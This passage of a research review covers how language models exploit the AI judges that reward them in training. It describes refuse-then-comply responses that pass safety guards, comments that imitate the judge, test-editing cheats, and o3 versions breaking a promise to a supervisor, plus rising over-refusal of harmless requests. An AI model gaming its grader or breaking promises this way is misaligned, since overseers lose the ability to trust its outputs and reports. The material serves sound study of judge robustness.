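When WildGuard's probability was the reward, the results depended on which reference judge labeled the responses. By Qwen3Guard's labels, the rate of harmful responses that WildGuard passed hardly changed. By gpt-oss-120b's labels, it rose in both runs, and the rise from 0.95% to 2.01% was significant.

Most of the responses behind that rise refused at first and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. Zhou and colleagues had added refusals by hand to harmful responses, but here the model learned to write them during training because WildGuard rewarded them.

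Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, offer a likely explanation for WildGuard's weakness. Its training data includes 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, and every refusal is labeled harmless. A guard trained on this data can learn to treat the words of a refusal as evidence of safety, whatever follows them. Feng and colleagues found a weaker form of the same shortcut in Qwen3Guard, which could explain why it also missed these responses.

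gpt-oss-120b did better here than in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where invented rules fooled it. StrongREJECT, which has its own grader, also gave the finished models worse scores than the original Llama (0.046 and 0.031, against 0.018). Still, nobody checked the WildGuard responses by hand, and the rise was significant in only one run. At the least, the result shows why a single reference judge isn't enough, since Qwen3Guard alone would have missed the problem.

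### Little sign of persuasion

Before training, Lee and colleagues tested whether Jev would change its verdict on a harmful response if they added an opinion, an appeal to authority or a claim that the content was safe. They scored 801 altered responses, apparently three versions of each of the 267 harmful ones. At most 1.7% of Jev's "harmful" verdicts flipped, and none of its confident verdicts did.

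This counts against the simplest explanation of Jev's blind spot, that it accepts harmful responses because they argue that they are safe. The wording of the question may partly explain the result, since it instructed Jev to judge the content and ignore any claims a response made about its own safety. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, a similar focus on content made GPT-4o-mini much more resistant to added refusals.

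The test was limited to fixed sentences added at the end, whereas a model in training can try thousands of variations and put them anywhere. Counting flipped verdicts also misses smaller changes that matter when the reward is based on a probability. If an added sentence lowered Jev's estimate from 40% to 20%, the verdict would stay the same but the reward would rise from 0.6 to 0.8. Lee and colleagues also cite other work in which natural-sounding additions to the context flipped confident verdicts by models of this kind.

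The researchers don't describe what the harmful responses that passed Jev had in common. The only pattern they identify, refusing and then complying, comes from the runs with WildGuard.

### Asking a stronger judge

The gate is useful only if a judge is wrong more often when it is uncertain. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, found that this holds to some extent. Their reward model made more mistakes on comparisons where it was uncertain, and sending those to a stronger judge worked better than sending the same number chosen at random. Jev's confidence can be informative too. In Li and colleagues' test of preference judgments, accepting Jev's confident verdicts and leaving the rest to GPT-6 was 0.9 points more accurate than using GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost.

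A second judge might not catch many of Jev's confident misses even if it saw them. When Jev was confident, gpt-4o-mini gave the same verdict 97% to 98% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found the same overlap outside safety, when judges checked texts against lists of criteria. Three inexpensive language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time.

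Delegation also changes the trained model's rewards. With Jev alone, a response rated 8% likely to be harmful gets a reward of 0.92, and one rated 6% likely gets 0.94. With delegation, the 8% response goes to gpt-4o-mini and gets 0 if that judge catches it, while the 6% response still gets 0.94. Lowering Jev's estimate by two percentage points can therefore raise the reward from 0 to 0.94, which gives the model a strong incentive to move into the blind spot. Lee and colleagues did not test whether this caused the rise in passed harm on Llama.

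The researchers did find a more immediate problem with false alarms. gpt-4o-mini caught 7 of the 9 uncertain responses that people considered harmful, but it also flagged 58% of the harmless ones. Training a model on such verdicts is likely to make it refuse more, and Llama's refusal rate on a set of harmless but alarming-sounding requests rose from 29% to 50% in one run and 39% in the other. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of the 9 and flagged 26% of the harmless responses, but the researchers did not train a model with it.

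### What people thought of the misses

The results so far depend on reference judges' labels, so Lee and colleagues had two people label 200 responses from the end of two Llama training runs that used Jev's probability as the reward. The sample included 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had labeled unsafe or controversial. In their final labels, the two people marked only eight of those 60 as harmful (13.3%, with an uncertainty range of 5% to 23%). Of the 18 among the 60 that Qwen3Guard had labeled unsafe, they marked two as harmful.

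If that rate is typical, Qwen3Guard overstates the number of harmful responses the judge passed by a factor of about nine. Its estimate for late in training in the two audited runs was just over 1% of responses to harmful requests, and the corrected figure would be about 0.12%. That correction is very rough because it is based on two harmful responses.

The two people didn't agree with each other much either. They gave different labels to 29 of the 193 responses that both felt able to judge, so they agreed on 85%. Most responses looked harmless to both, however, and two people who mostly answer "harmless" will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

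kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.21, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 81% agreement.

When the two people disagreed, the final label followed one of them, chosen in advance. Of the 60 flagged responses, 20 were called harmful by one person but not the other, and none by both. If the other person's labels had decided the disagreements, at least 12 of the 60 would have counted as harmful, raising the figure from 13.3% to at least 20%.

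Under the final labels, there were ten confident misses: the eight above and two more among responses that Qwen3Guard had also called safe. gpt-4o-mini caught none of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both much stronger, each caught one, the same one that gpt-oss-120b caught. With only ten cases, a judge that caught one could have a true catch rate anywhere from close to zero to about 45%.

### Errors or disputed cases

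A response that three strong judges and one of two people consider harmless may not be a miss. Lee and colleagues suggest that the judges' shared blind spot lies where people also find the line between harmful and harmless unclear. The two people never both called a confident miss harmful, which supports this suggestion, at least for these two runs.

Different rules could produce the same disagreements, even if each judge applied its own correctly. Jev applied a one-sentence definition of harm, the two people followed a published set of hazard categories, and Qwen3Guard has its own categories built in. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* describes a clear case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most answers to questions in regulated fields such as finance unsafe, on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't give such advice, while other judges accepted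 most of the same answers.

Disagreement at this level is common. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared language models as labelers on BeaverTails, a large set of safety examples. Every pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the items. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), pairs of automated safety judges had kappas between 0.47 and 0.66. The kappas for Lee and colleagues' two reference judges, 0.56 to 0.62, fell within that range.

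Agreement among judges is weak evidence that a response is harmless, because judges share errors. Jev's 30 confident misses on the WildGuard test set also contradict human labels that predate this training, although some of those labels may be disputable too. Disputed standards seem the better explanation for the responses that passed Jev in the audited runs. A plain judge error seems more likely for the responses that refuse and then comply, since refusing first doesn't make the requested content safer.

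The audit didn't cover the pass-or-fail runs, where passed harm rose most clearly. Without human labels, it is unclear whether that rise was real harm or more responses near a disputed line. Either way, a pass-or-fail reward is a poor fit because it gives full marks to any response on the permitted side of the line, however close.

### A safer model and its costs

Training with Jev's probability made Llama much safer by the usual benchmarks. This table shows results for the finished Llama models, with a figure for each of the two runs. The refusal column uses OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 harmless requests that sound harmful. For the last column, gpt-oss-120b compared the finished models' answers to ordinary instructions with the original model's answers.

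| Reward | HarmBench attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Answers preferred to the original's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Jev's probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Jev's probability, plus helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| Jev, pass or fail | 16.3%, 16.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| Jev, with gpt-4o-mini for uncertain cases | 2.3%, 9.7% | 49.7%, 39.3% | 17.0%, 26.2% |
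| WildGuard's probability | 4.0%, 6.3% | 59.1%, 19.6% | 40.3%, 45.2% |

The basic reward made answers worse because it rewarded any reply to an ordinary request that wasn't a refusal, so a curt reply scored as high as a good one. Llama's average answer shrank from 444 tokens to 183 in one run and 283 in the other. Adding a reward for helpfulness fixed most of the problem, and gpt-oss-120b then rated the trained Llama's answers above the original's. People did not check those ratings, and Liu and colleagues had shown that a trained model can fool this judge about the quality of its answers. On Qwen, the helpfulness reward narrowed the gap with the original model but didn't close it.

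The helpfulness reward should have discouraged over-refusal because it applied to ordinary and borderline prompts, but it didn't do so reliably. One Llama run with the reward refused far more harmless requests than the original model, while the other refused fewer. On Qwen, the share of harmless requests refused rose from 18% to 70% in one run and to 27% in the other, although the two runs differed only in random seed.

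Results also changed a lot during training. In the Llama run that ended with 1.7% of HarmBench attacks succeeding, the rate had been 11.0% at step 200. In a run that used gpt-4o-mini's verdicts, the rate fell from 73.0% at step 100 to 1.7% at step 200. A developer who tested only the last version would get a poor idea of how stable the method is.

The same conflict between safety and helpfulness occurs in other training methods. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes training Qwen3-4B using only a pass-or-fail reward from Qwen3Guard. With its reasoning mode off, the model became almost perfectly safe, but its refusal rate rose from 13% to 97%. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that combines a graded safety score with a helpfulness score, so that a safe but useless reply gets little reward and a seriously unsafe one gets none.

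The Qwen team also tried a combined reward, which penalized both unsafe answers and refusals and otherwise scored responses on helpfulness. The refusal rate then dropped to 5%. The measured loss of safety depends on the judge. WildGuard rated 98.1% of the model's responses safe, while the much larger Qwen3-235B rated only 86.5% safe.

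## What determines how far a model exploits its judge

School mathematics problems avoid most of the disagreement over labels that made Lee and colleagues' results uncertain, because a program can compare a model's final number with the known answer. Researchers can therefore count every wrong answer that a judge accepts.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used mathematics to compare two explanations of why models exploit some judges more than others. One is the capability gap, or how far the judge's ability exceeds the trained model's. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, write that exploitation "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy" (the trained model), and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models oversight success as a function of both systems' abilities. The other explanation is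 the judge's own accuracy, regardless of which model trains against it. A developer has to improve the judge whenever the trained model improves if the gap determines exploitation, but can use a good judge for longer if accuracy determines it.

### More accepted answers, no more correct ones

Wang trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a public set of school word problems. Before training, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems, respectively. Eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters supplied the reward. Wang tested 12 combinations of judge and trained model, with two to four runs of each. Each judge read the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, then answered yes or no without reasoning. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favored "yes".

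When Qwen2.5-3B judged the smaller model, the share of held-out answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% in 150 steps, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Average held-out accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points, about one standard error, in any of the 12 combinations. With the two least accurate judges, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 9% and 2%.

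A developer who checked only the answers written during training could have missed this. The accuracy of those answers rose in 11 of the 12 combinations, in this case from 24% to 39% at its peak. But they were sampled randomly, while the held-out test used the model's most likely answer. After 50 steps, accuracy was up 13 points with random sampling and 0.4 points on the most likely answer. Training had mostly made the model give the answers that were already most likely more often.

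Accuracy might also have stayed flat because the models had nothing more to learn from such short training, so Wang repeated the training with a gold reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The larger model's accuracy on 500 held-out problems rose by 5.4 points, so its failure to improve under the judges was due to their rewards. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its flat accuracy can't be attributed to the judges. In a similar control by Zhou, rewarding exact matches raised accuracy by 3 points without making the judge any more lenient.

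### The fooled fraction

Judges differ in how many wrong answers they accept before any training, so Wang measured how much of each judge's initial resistance disappeared. For each combination, Wang set a threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of correct answers at the start. FPR₀ is the share of wrong answers that it also accepted then, and FPR is the share it accepts later. The fooled fraction is:

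h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

The denominator is the share of wrong answers that the judge originally rejected. A value of 0 means the judge is no more lenient than before, and 1 means it accepts every wrong answer.

When Qwen2.5-3B judged the smaller model, FPR₀ was 0.265 and FPR later reached 0.86. Out of 1,000 wrong answers, the judge would have accepted 265 at first and 860 later, so it lost 595 of its original 735 rejections. That makes h = 0.595 / 0.735, or about 0.81. (Wang reports 0.82 after averaging over separate runs.)

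AUC, also called AUROC, measures the judge's accuracy before training. It is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The table lists the combinations from most to least accurate judge, with FPR and h averaged over steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | Trained model | AUC | FPR₀ | Later FPR | h | Steps until h reached 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
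| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 0.161 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 0.218 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 0.265 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 17.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 0.282 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 23.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 0.268 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 0.359 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 22.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 0.450 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 18.7 |
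| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 0.430 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 0.449 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 0.547 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.539 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.555 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 17.0 |

### Judge accuracy or capability gap

Models exploited the less accurate judges more deeply. The Spearman correlation between AUC and h was −0.69, where −1 would mean that the two rankings are exact opposites. With only 12 combinations, the uncertainty range is wide (−0.94 to −0.14), and the result depends heavily on Qwen2.5-7B. Without that judge's two combinations, the correlation weakens to about −0.45. A judge's size alone is a poor predictor of how far it will be exploited, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with h values of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 against the smaller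 model.

The capability gap correlated more weakly with depth (−0.30), and the correlation's range included zero, but the data can't formally separate the two explanations. Wang calculates the gap by putting the judge's AUC and the trained model's accuracy on a log-odds scale and subtracting one from the other. So for any one trained model, ranking the judges by gap gives the same order as ranking them by AUC. Only comparisons between the two trained models can distinguish the explanations.

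Wang chose two such comparisons in advance to test speed. In one, the gap was larger when Qwen2.5-3B judged the smaller model (2.40) than when Qwen2.5-7B judged the larger one (1.49), so under the gap explanation h should have taken at least as many steps to reach 0.5 with Qwen2.5-3B. It took about 26 steps with Qwen2.5-3B and about 90 with Qwen2.5-7B. The other comparison also went against the gap explanation. But across all 12 combinations, speed had no clear correlation with either measure, so it remains unclear what determines the speed.

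The experiment also barely covers the case Kenton and colleagues describe, in which the judge is weaker than the trained model. Only one judge, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than the model it judged, and it solved nearly as many problems (58.5%, compared with the model's 61%).

Kenton and colleagues trained a model that overtook its judge. The model was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash trained on competition-style maths, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which reasoned before giving its verdict. The model's reward rose while its accuracy fell. The model exploited the judge faster when they turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. That change made the judge less capable and also widened its disadvantage relative to the model, so the result fits both explanations.

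Mahmoud and colleagues trained models of different sizes against the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, which graded medical answers against lists of criteria. They looked at criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met. Three stronger judges unanimously rejected about 39% of these judgments early in training, and the share rose by about 25 points whether the trained model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. When the more accurate gpt-oss-120b judged the 7-billion-parameter model, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. This suggests that the judge's accuracy matters more than the capability gap between model and judge, at least for models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

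Zhou's results point to another limit, how often the trained model is wrong. If FNR is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, then:

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × FNR

A judge can overstate a model's accuracy by at most 1 − accuracy. The judge came close to that limit when Zhou's model had to answer without reasoning and was right about a fifth of the time. When the model could reason, it was right 84% of the time, and the judge overstated its accuracy by only 8.6 percentage points.

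### Why accuracy on a fixed test can mislead

AUC is measured on answers written before training, but training changes the answers the judge has to assess. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a small maths judge that could see the correct answers, which raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. Yet after about 450 steps, a model training against it had learned to earn reward with lone symbols and meaningless text. This did not happen in training against the less accurate original judge, although that judge also accepted such answers when the researchers tested it directly. They suspect that the model trained against the original judge was too weak to find those errors, which would mean that the model's ability matters after all.

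Judges that wrote out their reasoning were generally easier to mislead than judges trained to give a direct verdict, possibly because misleading text can steer the reasoning. One direct-verdict judge gave rewards that stayed close to the reference rewards throughout training. Wang limits the AUC finding to judges that were not fine-tuned to give direct verdicts.

How far a model exploits its judge also depends on the pattern of the judge's errors. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compared real monitors with simulated ones that made random errors. Simulated monitors that were 70% and 90% accurate worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. A model can learn to exploit errors only if they are systematic. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found that models exploited judges that accepted too much,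 but that errors did no harm when they preserved the ranking of answers.

### Fluent errors and open persuasion

In one problem from Wang's experiment, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The trained model got all three numbers right but added them up to 31 instead of 41. Qwen2.5-7B accepted the answer, which contained no praise, no claim that anyone had checked it and no message to the judge.

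In a sample of 220 accepted answers, 127 set the problem up wrongly, 54 had an arithmetic error and 28 misread a quantity. Most of the other 11 were correct or disputable. Accepted wrong answers were usually shorter than rejected ones, so the models weren't getting them accepted by writing more.

Kenton and colleagues' model turned to open persuasion, using authoritative language and inserting comments that imitated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its outputs when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

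The two experiments differ in too many ways to show what produced each kind of exploitation. Wang's models were much smaller and had first learned from plain worked solutions, so they may rarely have written anything persuasive for the judge to reward. The kind of exploitation affects which defenses can work. A judge can follow an instruction to ignore claims about an answer's quality and still accept a wrong sum, because the answer makes no such claim. Requiring the judge to solve the problem first, as Zhou did, addresses the error itself.

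As another defense, Kenton and colleagues also trained the model to act as a critic that argued against each solution before the judge decided. The judge then stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. The critic's comments needed a word limit, because without one the critic began to win almost every time by writing at length.

### An accidental case

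Unlike Wang, who set out to study exploitation, Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, came across it by accident in one of 16 runs that trained four models with four mixtures of rewards. In that run, Qwen3-4B learned to answer factual questions from the HotpotQA dataset, with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o could see the correct answers, which Wang's judges could not.

For about 400 steps, GPT-4o marked roughly 5% of the model's answers correct on SimpleQA, a set of questions that the model never trained on. The figure then jumped to about 95%, much like the late rise under Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges. None of the other runs showed this jump.

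Su checked whether the answers contained the reference answer or its main words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. About 40 of the 47 answers GPT-4o accepted had no match. Su does not explain why 31.3% is so far below the earlier peak.

Chance did not explain the result, because the score stayed between 32% and 34% when Su had GPT-4o judge the same answers five more times. Su then found that 59% of the model's HotpotQA answers had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented background section, compared with at most 13%.

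To test whether formatting caused the high scores, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to existing answers without changing their content. Scores for the other models rose by 7 to 13 points. The suspect model's score fell by 4 points on HotpotQA, as expected if it had already gained all it could from formatting, but rose by 10 points on SimpleQA. When a stronger model did the reformatting, the suspect model's scores fell on both. Su doesn't report checking that the reformatted answers stayed equally wrong, so some of the other models' gains may reflect corrections.

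Su replaced the judge's long instructions with a short prompt that asked only whether the two answers meant the same thing, and the problem has not returned. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the new prompt fixed it, because the problem had appeared in only one of 16 runs. At that rate, 20 runs in a row would be free of it about 28% of the time.

### Drift or belief

A model can exploit a judge without detecting that one exists. Before reinforcement learning began, one of Wang's smaller models had written two fluent but wrong solutions to a problem, and the judge had accepted one. Rewarding such answers is enough to make them more common.

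Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied what this drift carries over to new questions, using 814 training runs in which models either answered a factual question or said they didn't know. When a judge wrongly accepted an answer, the model mostly memorized it for that one question. A judge's preference for a certain form of answer did spread to new questions, and so did its doubts about a whole kind of question. In one test, changing the verdicts on 12 training answers about the capitals of former states, out of 750 training questions, raised the share of other such capitals that the model declined to name from 5% to 90%. The model had known all of those capitals before training.

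A model might also form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), researchers at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define it by how much a model's behavior changes when its beliefs about the grader change. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but stray text in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

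To measure this, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain choice and developers who want the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. Then:

grader gap = rate of the choice when the grader favors it − rate when the developers favor it

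Setting the two against each other matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might treat it as the developers' preference too. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please, but on three other tests the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

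The main results come from versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time after seeing documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time if the documents described one that rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version had broken its promise at about the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so their main effect was to make it honest when it believed that honesty would be rewarded.

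Learning to cheat during training had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained two open models that learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. On a neutral choice between two styles of code, the average grader gap was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points.

This evidence shows that some models act on beliefs about their graders, but it comes from one o3 training run and mostly short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways. Cheating alone doesn't prove that a model has such beliefs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' summary of the work, notes that a model can learn a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without considering the grader. Nobody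 has measured the grader gap for the models that Wang, Su or Kenton and colleagues trained. Drift is enough to explain Wang's results. Comments that imitate a judge look more deliberate, but they could also spread simply because they earned reward.

When a developer replaces the judge, a model that has drifted keeps its old behavior, which may not work on the new judge. A reward-seeking model could change its behavior as soon as it forms a belief about what the new judge rewards.

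### What safety experiments have tested

Wang, Su, Kenton and colleagues, and Yue and Vance all trained models on questions with known answers. The closest safety experiment is by Lee and colleagues, whose judges did not reason. Their gate-pass rate, which usually rose during training, is a false-positive rate for harmful content, so Wang's formula also applies to it. The value of h is about 0.04 and 0.22 for the two basic Llama runs with Jev's probability as the reward, and about 0.54 and 0.32 for the two with WildGuard's. But harmful responses also became rarer under Jev's probability reward, whereas wrong answers did not become rarer in Wang's experiment.

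Lee and colleagues did not test whether a more accurate safety judge is exploited less, or whether the capability gap matters. They trained two models of similar size and used only a few judges. The maths results also do not show whether reasoning protects a safety judge during training. The reward-seeking study is closer to safety because it tested for broken promises and falsified reports, but the grader in its documents was an automated code grader, not a judge applying a safety policy.

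Repeating Wang's experiment with safety judges would require responses that people agree are harmful or harmless. Even in maths, 17 of 300 accepted answers that the scoring program had called wrong turned out to be correct when checked. If human labels were as uncertain as those in Lee and colleagues' audit, it would be much harder to tell a change in the judge from errors in the labels.
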